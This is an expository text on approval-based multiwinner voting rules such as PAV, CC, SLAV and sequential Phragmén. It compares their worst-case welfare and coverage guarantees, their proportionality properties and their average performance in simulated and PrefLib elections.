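Lackner and Skowron could not find the exact guarantee for most rules, so they gave a lower and an upper bound. They proved each lower bound for all elections and usually found the upper bound by constructing one bad election for each committee size k, since a rule's guarantee cannot exceed its ratio in any election. The upper bound on PAV's welfare guarantee is 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k, where ⌊√k⌋ is √k rounded down. It comes from an election that limits all proportional rules. The table lists the bounds as they stood in 2020.

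| Seats | CC, utilitarian | PAV, utilitarian | PAV, representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.14 to 0.36 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.19 | 0.500 to 0.503 |

The range for PAV's representation guarantee is narrow at every committee size, so 1/2 is close to the true value. The range for its welfare guarantee is wider, with an upper bound more than three times the lower one for five seats and about twice the lower one for very large committees. Both welfare bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√k, so they show how fast the guarantee falls for large committees, but they give little information about small ones. With two or three seats, the upper bound is above 1, which is already the highest possible ratio.

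A wide range means that researchers haven't determined the rule's guarantee precisely, not that the rule behaves erratically. A better proof can raise the lower bound, and an election in which the rule does worse can lower the upper bound. For five seats, the 79-voter example from the proof lowers the upper bound from 0.80 to 0.61. In November 2026, Baychkov raised the lower bound for PAV to 2/√k − 2/k, which is 0.49 for five seats and 0.32 for 25. PAV's true utilitarian guarantee for five seats is therefore between 0.49 and 0.61.

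In most elections, a rule's ratio is well above even an exact guarantee. With three seats, PAV's proved minimum welfare ratio is about 0.49, but its ratio in the 55-voter election is 0.89. In Lackner and Skowron's simulations with 20 seats, where the proved minimum is now about 0.35, PAV's average ratio was above 0.95. The worst elections also tend to need many voters and a particular structure. In the bad election for CC, 100 voters share the same five candidates and the ratio is 0.208. If only three voters share them, the ratio is 7/15, or about 0.47.

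A rule's two guarantees usually come from different elections. In the election where PAV covers only 50 of a possible 90 voters, it elects the same committee as AV, so its utilitarian ratio is 1. In the election where it reaches 61% of the highest welfare, it covers 59 of a possible 69 voters, or 86%. A rule with guarantees of 0.49 and 0.5 may therefore never have both ratios that low in the same election.

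Showing that one rule has a better guarantee than another requires a lower bound for the first and an upper bound for the second. PAV has a better utilitarian guarantee than CC for every committee size of three or more, because PAV's improved lower bound is above CC's exact value of 1/k. If the ranges between two rules' bounds overlap, a higher lower bound for one rule may only reflect a better proof.

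## Comparing rules by their two guarantees (2020)

Lackner and Skowron plotted a dozen rules by their two guarantees, with welfare on one axis and coverage on the other. AV lies at one end and CC at the other. Rules with quite different aims, such as dividing seats proportionally or protecting the least satisfied voter, can be plotted on the same graph. Most of them appear as small rectangles rather than points, because their guarantees are still known only to lie between two bounds.

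### The rules and their bounds

Five of these rules have not appeared in the previous sections:

- Sequential PAV fills the seats one by one, each time with the candidate who adds most to the PAV score.
- Sainte-Laguë approval voting (SLAV) is the Thiele method with weights 1, 1/3, 1/5, .... PAV's weights match the D'Hondt method of dividing seats among parties, which favours large parties. SLAV's weights match the Sainte-Laguë method, which treats large and small parties more evenly.
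- The p-geometric rule is the Thiele method with weights 1, 1/p, 1/p², ..., where p is at least 1.
- Leximin-Phragmén chooses the whole committee at once. Each member costs one unit, which the member's supporters share. The rule picks the committee and the division of costs that make the highest payment by any voter as low as possible, then the second highest, and so on.
- Minimax approval voting counts, for each voter, the candidates on which the ballot and the committee differ. It elects the committee for which the largest of these counts is smallest.

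The table gives the bounds known in 2020. For the geometric rule, z is the solution of z^z = p^k, and the figures for 25 seats use p = 2.

| Rule | Utilitarian guarantee | 25 seats | Representation guarantee | 25 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 1/k | 0.04 |
| PAV | 1/(2 + √k) to 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | 0.14 to 0.36 | 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2) | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Sequential PAV | 1/(2√k) to 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | 0.10 to 0.36 | 1/(ln k + 2) to 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2) | 0.19 to 0.51 |
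| Sequential Phragmén | 1/(5√k + 1) to 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k | 0.038 to 0.36 | 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2) | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| SLAV | 1/(2 + √(2k)) to 3/(2⌊√k⌋) | 0.11 to 0.30 | 3/5 to 2/3 + 1/(9k − 6) | 0.60 to 0.67 |
| p-geometric | 1/(1 + z) to 2/z + 1/k | 0.11 to 0.28 | 1 − 1/p to p/(p + k/(k + 2)) | 0.50 to 0.68 |
| Monroe | 1/k | 0.04 | 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(k − 1) | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Leximin-Phragmén | 1/k | 0.04 | 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/(4k − 2) | 0.50 to 0.51 |
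| Sequential CC | 1/k | 0.04 | 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k | 0.64 |
| CC | 1/k | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For large committees, the welfare guarantees of PAV, sequential PAV, sequential Phragmén and SLAV shrink in proportion to 1/√k. The geometric rule's guarantee shrinks faster, roughly like (ln k)/k. Monroe's rule, leximin-Phragmén and the two versions of CC stay at the baseline of 1/k.

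Many of the representation guarantees are close to one half. For sequential Phragmén, this follows from how much money voters receive and spend. Let M be the highest possible coverage, v the number of voters the rule covers, and t the time at which it fills the last seat. By then each voter has received t units, and the covered voters have paid k units in total, so t is at least k/v. The best committee covers at least M − v voters who have spent nothing, and at least one of its k members is supported by at least (M − v)/k of them. These supporters cannot hold more than one unit together, or they would already have bought that member a seat, so t is at most k/(M − v). The two bounds on t together imply that v is at least M − v, and so at least half of M.

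SLAV guarantees more than one half because its weights fall faster after the first member. In the proof for PAV, every covered voter offsets one voter whom the rule leaves out. Under SLAV, a voter who approves one committee member gains at least 1/3 of a point from another, so if CC covers that voter too, the voter offsets only 2/3 of a left-out voter. If CC covers every voter whom SLAV covers, then M − v is at most 2v/3, so v is at least 3/5 of M. Voters whom SLAV covers but CC misses do not weaken the bound.

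Sequential PAV has the widest range. Each covered voter contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k ≤ ln k + 1 points to its score, so at least one of the k steps adds at most v(ln k + 1)/k. Some candidate would add at least (M − v)/k at every step, so v is at least M/(ln k + 2). This bound on the ratio tends to zero as committees grow, although the rule's ratio is not much below one half in any election in the article. Lackner and Skowron left the true value open.

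### Why Monroe's rule matches CC on welfare

Monroe's rule, which divides voters into equal groups, has a utilitarian guarantee of exactly 1/k, the same as CC's. Researchers usually count it among the proportional rules, so one might have expected it to compromise between AV and CC.

One election of the kind used in Lackner and Skowron's proof has 25 seats and 25 groups of 101 voters. In each group, 100 voters approve the group's own candidate and 25 popular candidates, who are the same for every group. The last voter approves only the group's candidate. Each popular candidate has 2,500 approvals, so AV elects all 25, with a welfare of 62,500. Monroe's rule elects the 25 group candidates, because only they can give every voter an approved member. Their welfare is 2,525, so the utilitarian ratio is 0.04.

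AV's committee leaves out only 25 of the 2,525 voters. Monroe's rule thus loses 96% of the welfare to gain 1% of the coverage. Like CC, it counts at most one approved member per voter, and its equal groups don't reward a second one.

Leximin-Phragmén elects the same 25 group candidates. With this committee, each voter carries a load of exactly 1/101, while any other committee leaves some voter with no load and so gives another voter more than 1/101. Sequential Phragmén elects the popular candidates instead, because at each step, sharing a new member's load among 2,500 supporters keeps the largest load much lower than sharing it among the 101 supporters of a group candidate. PAV also elects the popular candidates. Both Phragmén rules spread the same kind of load, but for large committees leximin-Phragmén, which is harder to compute, has the worse welfare guarantee.

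Because Monroe's rule assigns voters to members in equal groups, it can even elect a committee when another would be better for some voters and worse for none. In another of the article's examples, 24 voters fill two seats. Twenty voters approve c1 and the other four approve c2, so {c1, c2} gives every voter one approved member. Candidates c3 and c4 have 11 supporters each, with no overlap. Under Monroe's rule each member represents 12 voters, so {c1, c2} scores only 12 + 4 = 16, while {c3, c4} scores 22 and wins. Two voters then have no approved member, and the other 22 still have one each.

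### Minimax approval voting

Minimax approval voting has a guarantee of 0 on both measures. Suppose there are five seats and 20 candidates, and one voter approves 15 of the candidates while 999 voters approve the other five. A committee of five of the first voter's candidates differs from every ballot on ten candidates. Replacing any of them with the majority's candidates raises the first voter's difference to at least 12. The rule minimizes the largest difference, so it elects five of the first voter's candidates. That committee receives five approvals out of a possible 4,995 and covers one voter out of 1,000. As the majority grows, both ratios approach zero.

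The voter with 15 approvals is far from every committee of five, and the rule depends only on the largest distance. It still satisfies Pareto efficiency, since any committee that is better for the 999 voters has fewer members the first voter approves. Monroe's rule and sequential Phragmén violate that axiom, so the axiom and the two guarantees rank these rules very differently.

### From AV to CC by changing one number

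With p = 1, the geometric rule is identical to AV. As p grows, a voter's second and later approved committee members count for less relative to the first. In an election with n voters, once p is at least n + 1, these later members, summed over all voters, add less to the score than covering one more voter, so the rule elects a committee of maximum coverage.

In the 55-voter election, the rule elects AV's committee {c1, c2, c3} for p below √1.5 (about 1.22) and the compromise {c1, c2, c4} for p between √1.5 and 6. Above 6, it elects CC's committee, because a second member for the thirty voters then counts for less than a first member for the last five.

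Larger elections show more intermediate steps. Suppose there are 25 seats, 799 voters approve the same 25 candidates, called the xs, and each of 25 other groups of 100 voters approves one candidate of its own. The table shows how many xs the rule elects and its committee's ratios, next to the minimum ratios that the 2020 bounds guarantee in every election with 25 seats.

| Rule | xs elected | Utilitarian ratio | Guaranteed | Representation ratio | Guaranteed |
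|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV (p = 1) | 25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| p = 1.1 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| p = 1.5 | 6 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| p = 2 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| p = 5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| p = 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.90 |
| CC | 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to at most p/(p − 1), so the winning committee's score is at most p/(p − 1) times its coverage. CC's committee scores at least M, so the winning committee does too. Its coverage is therefore guaranteed to be at least M(p − 1)/p.

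Most of the change happens between p = 1.1 and p = 2. Under the 2-geometric rule, a group must double in size to earn one more seat, whereas under PAV it needs only a fixed number of additional voters. That is why the 2-geometric rule gives the 799 voters three seats and PAV gives them seven. The difference widens in larger committees. With 100 seats, the 2-geometric rule's utilitarian guarantee is at most 0.10, while PAV's is at least 0.18 by the bound Baychkov proved in 2026.

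Lackner and Skowron conclude that adjusting p can produce any desired compromise between the two guarantees. However, p has to suit the committee size, because with a fixed p the welfare guarantee moves towards CC's as seats are added.

### The ranking with 25 seats

With 25 seats, the table's lower bound for sequential Phragmén is 1/26, below Monroe's exact value of 1/25. Sequential Phragmén always elects the most approved candidate first, which raises its bound to 1/25, but this only equals Monroe's value. The formula 1/(5√k + 1) exceeds 1/k from 27 seats onwards, so for smaller committees these bounds do not show that sequential Phragmén has the better guarantee. With 100 seats they do, but the proven advantage is modest, at least 0.0196 against 0.01.

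The same test gives better results for the other rules. Sequential PAV's bound exceeds the baseline with five or more seats, and SLAV's does with six or more. SLAV guarantees more coverage than PAV with four or more seats, because its minimum of 3/5 exceeds PAV's upper bound. It is not known whether SLAV or sequential CC guarantees more coverage with 25 seats, because sequential CC's 0.64 lies within the range of possible values for SLAV's guarantee.

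With 25 seats, PAV's newer lower bound is 0.32, which is above the upper bounds for SLAV (0.30) and the 2-geometric rule (0.28), so PAV has a better guarantee than either. (The published election for SLAV's upper bound has too few voters outside the main group to fill the remaining seats, but the argument works if more such voters are added.) Sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén have the same upper bound as PAV, 0.36, so neither can beat PAV's guarantee by more than 0.04. These bounds are not enough to determine which of the three has the best guarantee.

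### A limit on the welfare of proportional rules

These three rules have the same upper bound because it follows from a requirement they all satisfy, which Lackner and Skowron call weak proportionality. It applies only to elections that resemble a vote for party lists, in which any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common. Voters with the same ballot form a party. If every party's proportional share of the k seats is a whole number, and every party has enough candidates to fill its share, the rule must give each party exactly that many seats. The requirement does not constrain other elections, such as the 55-voter election, where the parties' shares are 1.64, 1.09 and 0.27 seats.

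For example, suppose 100 voters fill 100 seats, so that each voter's proportional share is one seat. Ten voters form a party and all approve the same 100 candidates, while the other 90 each approve a single candidate of their own. A proportional rule gives the party ten seats and each of the other voters one, for a total of 10 × 10 + 90 = 190 approvals. AV gives all the seats to the party, for a total of 100 × 10 = 1,000 approvals. The proportional rule's utilitarian ratio is therefore 190/1,000, or 0.19.

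In general, let the party have s of the k voters. The proportional committee has s² + (k − s) approvals and AV's has s·k, which gives a ratio of

- s/k + 1/s − 1/k

A larger party raises the first term, because its members share more of the proportional committee. A smaller party raises the second, because AV's committee then has fewer approvals. The two terms are equal when s is √k. If √k is not a whole number, rounding it down gives a ratio of at most 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k.

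Brill and Peters note that the limit also holds for rules that satisfy JR. In the example, a quota is one voter, so JR requires a seat for each of the 90 lone voters and leaves at most ten for the party's candidates. Even this minimal protection for small groups limits welfare to at most 19% of the highest possible in this election.

### The limit on coverage

Lackner and Skowron also state that no rule with weak proportionality can guarantee more than 3/4 + 3/(8k − 4) of the highest possible coverage. Their example, for an even number of seats k, is an election with 2k voters. Half of the voters form a party with k candidates, and each of the others approves only one candidate of their own. With 100 seats, there are 100 voters in the party and 100 lone voters. If the party receives its proportional share of 50 seats, the other 50 seats cover 50 lone voters, so the committee covers 150 voters.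 One seat for the party and 99 for lone voters would cover 199, so the ratio is 150/199, or about 0.754.

However, weak proportionality applies only when every share is a whole number of seats. In this election, the party is owed 50 seats but each lone voter is owed half a seat, so a rule can satisfy weak proportionality and still elect CC's committee.

Weak proportionality places no limit on the representation guarantee. Whenever it applies, every party is entitled to at least one seat, so a proportional committee covers all the voters. A rule that elects such a committee in these elections and CC's committee in all others therefore satisfies weak proportionality and always reaches the maximum coverage.

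The limit of about 3/4 does hold under EJR. The 100 party members make up 50 quotas of two voters and approve the same 100 candidates, so at least one of them must approve at least 50 committee members. They all have the same ballot, so the party must receive at least 50 seats. Lower quota, the requirement that every party get at least its share rounded down, has the same effect. In *The Price of Justified Representation*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) use Lackner and Skowron's election with EJR as the requirement and prove that EJR committees can always reach 3/4. JR alone imposes no such limit, since CC satisfies JR.

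### A rule that exceeds both limits

Lackner and Skowron at first conjectured that proportionality was a kind of compromise between welfare and coverage. They dropped the idea after constructing a non-proportional rule with better guarantees. Their rule, α-CC-AV, first fills a share α of the seats, rounded up, with the candidates who together cover the most voters. It then fills the other seats with the most approved remaining candidates.

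The best αk members of CC's committee cover at least a share α of the voters that the whole committee covers, so the representation guarantee is at least α. If r seats remain after the first stage, the final committee contains the r most approved candidates, whichever stage they enter in. Rounding reduces r by at most one, so the utilitarian guarantee is at least 1 − α − 1/k.

Lackner and Skowron claim that with α = 0.76 the rule has better guarantees than any rule with weak proportionality, for every committee of 81 or more seats. The welfare part is correct. The rule guarantees 0.24 − 1/k and a weakly proportional rule at most 2/⌊√k⌋ − 1/k, so the rule does better whenever 2/⌊√k⌋ is below 0.24, which is true from 81 seats onwards because ⌊√k⌋ is then at least 9. With 81 seats, the rule guarantees 0.228 and a weakly proportional rule at most 0.210.

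The coverage part of the claim requires EJR or lower quota, because weak proportionality is not enough. With either property, a rule's representation guarantee is at most 3/4 + 3/(8k − 4), which is below 0.76 for committees of k ≥ 39 seats. The claim is therefore true for all rules that satisfy EJR, including PAV, and for those that satisfy lower quota, including sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén. It is false for the rule that switches between proportional committees and CC's, because that rule has a representation guarantee of 1.

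Better guarantees do not make α-CC-AV a better rule in ordinary elections. With three seats, 0.76 × 3 rounds up to 3, so in the 55-voter election it elects CC's committee, whose utilitarian ratio is 0.61. PAV's committee has a ratio of 0.89 and covers 91% as many voters. The fixed split can also waste seats. Suppose there are 100 seats, and all voters approve the same 100 candidates and no others. One member covers everybody, so the first stage may fill its other 75 seats with candidates nobody approves, unless a tie-breaking rule prevents it. The final committee then has only 25 approved members, while PAV's has 100.

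### Winning on both ratios without being proportional

The α-CC-AV rule is not required to represent any particular group. In the election with 100 voters and 100 seats, it gives the first 76 seats to one party candidate and 75 lone voters' candidates, and the other 24 to more party candidates. The party's ten voters receive 25 seats instead of their proportional ten. Fifteen lone voters receive none, although each makes up a full quota, so the committee fails JR.

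A single election can show the same separation. Suppose 135 voters fill 12 seats, and three parties have 96, 30 and 9 supporters. PAV gives them nine, three and no seats. Now give the largest party ten seats and the other two one each:

| Seats for the three parties | Welfare | Utilitarian ratio | Coverage | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3, 0 (PAV) | 954 | 0.83 | 126 | 0.93 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 999 | 0.87 | 135 | 1 |

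The second committee is better on both ratios, but the 30 voters of the middle party are owed 2.7 seats and receive one. They make up more than two quotas and agree on enough candidates, so the committee violates EJR. Welfare rises because seats move to the largest party, and coverage rises because the smallest party gets its first member. The middle party loses seats, but its voters still have one approved member, so they count in full towards coverage.

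Lackner and Skowron concluded that proportionality is a third, independent aim. In *Proportionality Degree of Multiwinner Rules*, Skowron (2018) measures it by how many committee members voters approve of, on average, in a group with enough shared candidates. By that measure, PAV ranks above sequential PAV, which ranks above sequential Phragmén. The two guarantees of 2020 could not establish this order.

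## Ratios measured on real and simulated elections

A guarantee reflects only the worst election, so in their 2020 article Lackner and Skowron also measured the average ratios of 13 rules, both in elections derived from real rankings and in randomly generated elections.

### How they built the elections

The real data came from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. PrefLib held very few approval elections, so Lackner and Skowron turned rankings into approval ballots. For each ranked election and each number i from 1 to 20, they assumed that every voter approves the top i candidates in their ranking. They considered committees of 4 to 20 seats.

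The other three collections contain 10,000 random elections each, with 100 candidates, 50 voters and 20 seats. Every voter approves two, three or four candidates, but the models differ in how alike the ballots are:

- In the uniform model, each voter approves candidates at random, independently of the others.
- In the Mallows model, voters' rankings are noisy copies of one reference ranking, and voters approve the candidates at the top. The amount of noise varies between elections.
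- In the Pólya urn model, voters draw ballots from an urn that starts with one copy of every possible ballot. Each drawn ballot goes back with many extra copies, so later voters often cast the same one.

Lackner and Skowron kept only elections in which AV's representation ratio and CC's utilitarian ratio were both at most 0.9, to exclude those in which one committee is almost perfect on both totals. This left 364 PrefLib elections.

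Leximin-Phragmén took too long to compute and is missing from the results. In a few small trials it seemed to perform like Monroe's rule.

### The averages beside the guarantees

The table compares the mean ratios with the lowest ratios that the proved bounds allow for 20 seats. The PrefLib elections have 20 seats or fewer, and smaller committees have higher guarantees.

| Rule | Welfare: proved minimum | Uniform | PrefLib | Coverage: proved minimum | Uniform | PrefLib |
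|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.836 | 0.862 |
| 1.5-geometric | 0.17 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.33 | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| PAV | 0.35 | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.50 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Sequential PAV | 0.11 | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.20 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.973 | 0.50 | 0.948 | 0.951 |
| 2-geometric | 0.12 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| SLAV | 0.12 | 0.931 | 0.945 | 0.60 | 0.983 | 0.986 |
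| 5-geometric | 0.07 | 0.902 | 0.910 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Monroe | 0.05 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| Sequential CC | 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.788 | 0.64 | 0.975 | 0.991 |
| CC | 0.05 | 0.806 | 0.736 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax | 0 | 0.817 | 0.607 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.725 |

AV guarantees 1/20 of the best possible coverage, and CC guarantees 1/20 of the best possible welfare. Their average ratios are much higher: AV averages at least 0.83 on coverage in all four collections, and CC averages between 0.64 and 0.81 on welfare.

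No voter in the three random collections approves more than four candidates, so elections as bad as the guarantee allows cannot occur there. The bad election for CC requires many voters who approve the same 20 candidates. With at most four approvals per voter, a committee's welfare is at most four times its coverage. If M is the maximum coverage, AV's committee has at most 4M approvals and CC's has at least M, so CC always reaches at least a quarter of the highest welfare. By a similar argument, AV always reaches at least a quarter of the maximum coverage.

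The rules' average welfare mostly follows the order of their guarantees. PAV, sequential PAV and sequential Phragmén, whose guarantees shrink like 1/√k, average between 0.957 and 0.982 in the four collections. SLAV comes next, then Monroe's rule, and CC is near the bottom. The 2-geometric rule is an exception. With 20 seats its guarantee is at most 0.33, below PAV's minimum, yet its average welfare is never more than 0.021 below PAV's. Since this rule is not proportional, Lackner and Skowron concluded that proportionality does not explain why the best compromise rules do so well.

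The guarantees predict coverage less well. Monroe's rule can guarantee at most 0.55, less than SLAV or sequential CC, but it averages 0.993 in the uniform collection, more than either. With 50 voters and 20 seats, each member represents only two or three voters. Few candidates have more supporters than that, so the requirement of equal groups rarely matters and Monroe's rule behaves much like CC.

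The 5-geometric rule beats sequential CC on both averages in every collection. It also beats Monroe's rule on both, except in the urn collection, where Monroe's rule gives slightly more welfare. Lackner and Skowron recommend PAV, its sequential versions, sequential Phragmén and the 2-geometric rule as the best compromises, and SLAV if coverage matters somewhat more.

Most differences between the averages are statistically significant, but with 10,000 elections even tiny differences can be. In the uniform collection, PAV's lead of 0.002 over the 2-geometric rule is significant, although it amounts to only about a tenth of an approval per committee.

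The order of the rules does not depend much on the size of the elections. In the 2018 version of the article, Lackner and Skowron used 500 uniform profiles with 20 candidates and five seats, and 243 PrefLib elections with three to seven seats. They found largely the same order, with PAV as the best compromise.

### The filter and the cut rankings

Lackner and Skowron discarded every election in which AV scored above 0.9 on CC's measure or CC scored above 0.9 on AV's, so neither rule can average more than 0.9 on the other's measure. AV's coverage of 0.862 on PrefLib is therefore close to its maximum. The filter sets no such limit for the other rules. The averages describe only elections in which the choice between AV and CC makes a clear difference, and Lackner and Skowron do not report how many elections they discarded.

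The filter also keeps some elections that have a good compromise. In the elections that remain, PAV still averages about 0.96 on both measures.

Cutting rankings into approval ballots creates further problems. The researchers set one number of approvals for all voters in a PrefLib profile, whereas real voters choose their own cut-offs, so one may approve two candidates and another fifteen. The cut-off can also determine whether welfare and coverage conflict at all. If every voter approves only their first choice, welfare and coverage are equal for every committee, so AV and CC tie.

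One ranked election can also supply several of the 364 profiles, each with a different cut-off. These profiles are not independent, although the significance tests assume they are, so the PrefLib collection contains less evidence than its size suggests.

### Arbitrary tie-breaking

The guarantees use the worst of the tied committees, but Lackner and Skowron computed only one winning committee per rule in their experiments to save computing time, and broke ties arbitrarily. This difference matters most for CC, which gives the same score to all committees that cover the same number of voters.

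*Welfare vs. Representation in Participatory Budgeting* gives an example in which a city has $1,000 to spend. District A has 100 residents, district B has 90 and district C has 10, and each resident approves every project in their own district and no others. District A has two projects that cost $200 each and six that cost $100 each. B has three at $200 each and three at $150 each, and C has one at $150 and one at $100. The highest possible welfare is 800, reached by funding all eight projects in A, each approved by 100 residents.

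A rule that maximises coverage must fund something in each district. It could fund one $200 project in A, all three in B and the $150 project in C, for a welfare of 380 and a utilitarian ratio of 0.475. It could also spend exactly $1,000 on all six cheap projects in A, two $150 projects in B and the cheap one in C, for a welfare of 790 and a utilitarian ratio of 0.99. Both choices cover all 200 residents. The second is better on both ratios than PAV's outcome, which reaches 0.96 and 0.95.

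In the urn collection, where many ballots are identical, a few seats may be enough to give every voter a candidate they approve. The remaining seats then don't affect the CC score, so they may go to candidates nobody approves. CC's welfare averages 0.644 in this collection, and sequential CC's averages 0.602, its lowest value in any collection. Breaking ties in favor of candidates with more approvals would raise both figures.

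Ties also affect AV. In a typical uniform election, about 19 candidates have three or more approvals and about 26 have exactly two, so AV's last seat often goes to one of these 26. Which of them is chosen does not change the welfare, but some would cover two new voters and others none.

### What a random committee would score

Whether a ratio of 0.806 is high depends on what a randomly chosen committee would score. If we ignore the filter, we can estimate that score from the parameters of the uniform model alone.

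Fifty voters approve three candidates each on average, which makes 150 approvals. A random committee of 20 out of 100 candidates receives a fifth of them, or 30. Each voter approves a given candidate with probability 0.03, so on average about 22 candidates have no approvals, 34 have one, 26 have two, 13 have three and 6 have four or more. The 20 most approved candidates together have about 67 approvals, which is the highest possible welfare. The random committee's utilitarian ratio is therefore about 30/67, or 0.45.

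The probability that the random committee includes nobody a voter approves of is 0.64 for voters with two approvals, 0.51 for those with three and 0.40 for those with four. The average is 0.52, so the committee covers about 24 of the 50 voters. The maximum coverage is harder to calculate, but it can be estimated from AV's results. AV's committee has about 44% of all approvals, which implies that it covers about 40 voters. Its mean representation ratio is 0.836, so the maximum must be about 48. The random committee's representation ratio is therefore about 24/48, or 0.5.

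In this model, a random committee reaches roughly half of the maximum welfare and half of the maximum coverage. A more informative scale would give the random committee 0 and the best committee 1. On that scale, PAV's welfare is about 0.93 and CC's about 0.65, and AV's coverage is about 0.67. The order of the rules stays the same, but the gaps between them are larger.

A random committee's score varies between elections, so the same ratio can reflect different levels of performance. With 25 candidates for 20 seats, a random committee receives 80% of all approvals on average, so its average utilitarian ratio is at least 0.8.

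Uncontroversial candidates also raise the ratios. Suppose the 55-voter election gains a fourth seat and a candidate whom everybody approves. AV and CC both add this candidate, which raises the welfare of AV's committee from 90 to 145 and that of CC's from 55 to 110. CC's committee still has 35 fewer approvals than AV's, but its utilitarian ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.76. Every committee with the new candidate has a representation ratio of 1, so AV's rises from 0.55 to 1.

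### How much the two aims conflict

A rule may have a low ratio because the aims conflict or because of how the rule selects committees. Elkind and colleagues separated these causes by computing the best possible committees. They generated 100 elections from each of three models, with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats in each election. In the first model, each voter approves each candidate with probability 0.1. In the other two, voters and candidates are random points on a line or in a square, and voters approve the candidates within a fixed distance. The researchers set this distance so that voters approve ten candidates on average, because JR is especially demanding with ballots of that length.

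Elkind and colleagues used an integer program to find the committee with the highest welfare for each required share of the maximum coverage, from 0 to 100% in steps of one percentage point. They did this once over all committees and once over only those that satisfy JR. The curves show how much welfare must be given up to reach each level of coverage.

| Model | Welfare lost by requiring JR alone | Welfare lost by requiring maximum coverage |
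|---|---|---|
| Independent approvals | none | 12% |
| Points on a line | about 4% | 21.5% |
| Points in a square | about 1.5% | 25% |

These losses are far below the worst case, since requiring JR with ten seats can lose at least 47% of the welfare in a bad election. Once the committee must reach 80% of the maximum coverage, also requiring JR causes no further loss of welfare. In the first model, a committee of maximum coverage can keep 88% of the highest welfare, which is more than CC's 0.806 in Lackner and Skowron's uniform collection. The elections differ in size and ballot length, so tie-breaking may explain only part of that gap.

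Elkind and colleagues also did the reverse, looking for the highest coverage at each required level of welfare. Requiring JR makes no difference until the committee must keep 85% of the highest welfare on the line, or 94% in the square. Beyond these points, some elections have no committee that meets both JR and the welfare requirement. They counted coverage in those elections as zero, so the steep fall in the averages reflects the growing number of such elections as well as lower coverage.

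They also tested a quick method that needs no integer program. It adds the candidates who cover the most new voters until the committee satisfies JR, then fills each remaining seat to raise whichever of the two ratios is lower. Its committee had the highest welfare possible for its level of coverage in 52% of the elections with independent approvals, 33% of those on the line and 15% of those in the square. In the other elections, its welfare was on average 1 to 2.5 percentage points below that maximum.

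### Multiplying the two ratios

The frontier does not show which of its committees is best. In *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023) multiplied the two ratios to get a single score. They wanted to find out whether discussion before a vote can make up for a simple voting rule.

Mehra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of elections with 50 candidates and five seats, using the same 0.9 filter as Lackner and Skowron. The voters form a majority of 80 and a minority of 20, and each group has its own reference ranking. Each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for every candidate and approves about ten favourites. During a discussion, voters take turns announcing their utilities, and listeners move theirs closer to the speaker's if the difference is not too large.

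Before any discussion, AV scored 0.838, PAV scored 0.92, and the method of equal shares, a proportional rule that gives each voter an equal budget for buying seats, scored 0.917. After one round of discussion in groups that mixed majority and minority voters, AV scored 0.953. After five rounds with changing groups, it scored 0.984, about 7% more than PAV and equal shares had scored without discussion.

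This comparison favours AV, because only AV has the benefit of discussion. Discussion also makes opinions more alike, and if all ballots were the same, AV would reach both maxima. The score compares the committee with the voters' opinions after discussion, not their original ones. Before discussion, AV elected no candidate who was more popular with the minority than with the majority. After five rounds with changing groups, it elected an average of 0.65 such candidates, still less than the one seat out of five that would match the minority's share.

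The scores are not directly comparable with Lackner and Skowron's averages either, because Mehra and colleagues measure welfare by the hidden utilities, including what voters gain from members they did not approve. Even AV can therefore fall short of the maximum.

When the two ratios are multiplied, a committee that loses 1% of its welfare keeps its score if its coverage rises by about 1%. In the 55-voter election, AV's committee scores 0.55, CC's 0.61 and the compromise {c1, c2, c4} 0.81. The compromise has 80 approvals and covers 50 voters, so covering one more voter raises its score as much as adding 1.6 approvals, or 2% of its welfare. AV's committee has 90 approvals and covers 30 voters, so one more covered voter is equivalent to three approvals.

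In general, one more covered voter is worth as many approvals as the average covered voter gives to committee members. With three seats that number is at most three, but in a committee of 100 with long ballots it could be 30 or more. The product therefore gives coverage more weight when voters approve many members, whether or not the organisers want that.

One advantage of the product is that it ranks committees within a single election by welfare times coverage, so the two maxima don't affect the order. They matter only when researchers average scores across several elections.

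Which rule scores higher can depend on how the two ratios are weighted. On the PrefLib elections, the product of the two mean ratios is 0.932 for both PAV and SLAV. PAV has the higher utilitarian ratio and SLAV the higher representation ratio, so PAV scores higher if we square the utilitarian ratio before multiplying, and SLAV scores higher if we square the representation ratio instead.

### Other experiments, including real ballots

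*Welfare vs. Representation in Participatory Budgeting* includes tests on real participatory budgeting votes and two synthetic collections. Two variants of the method of equal shares, then called Rule X, did as well as PAV on average, although their worst-case guarantees are lower. Unlike PAV, they always produce a proportional outcome when projects have different costs.

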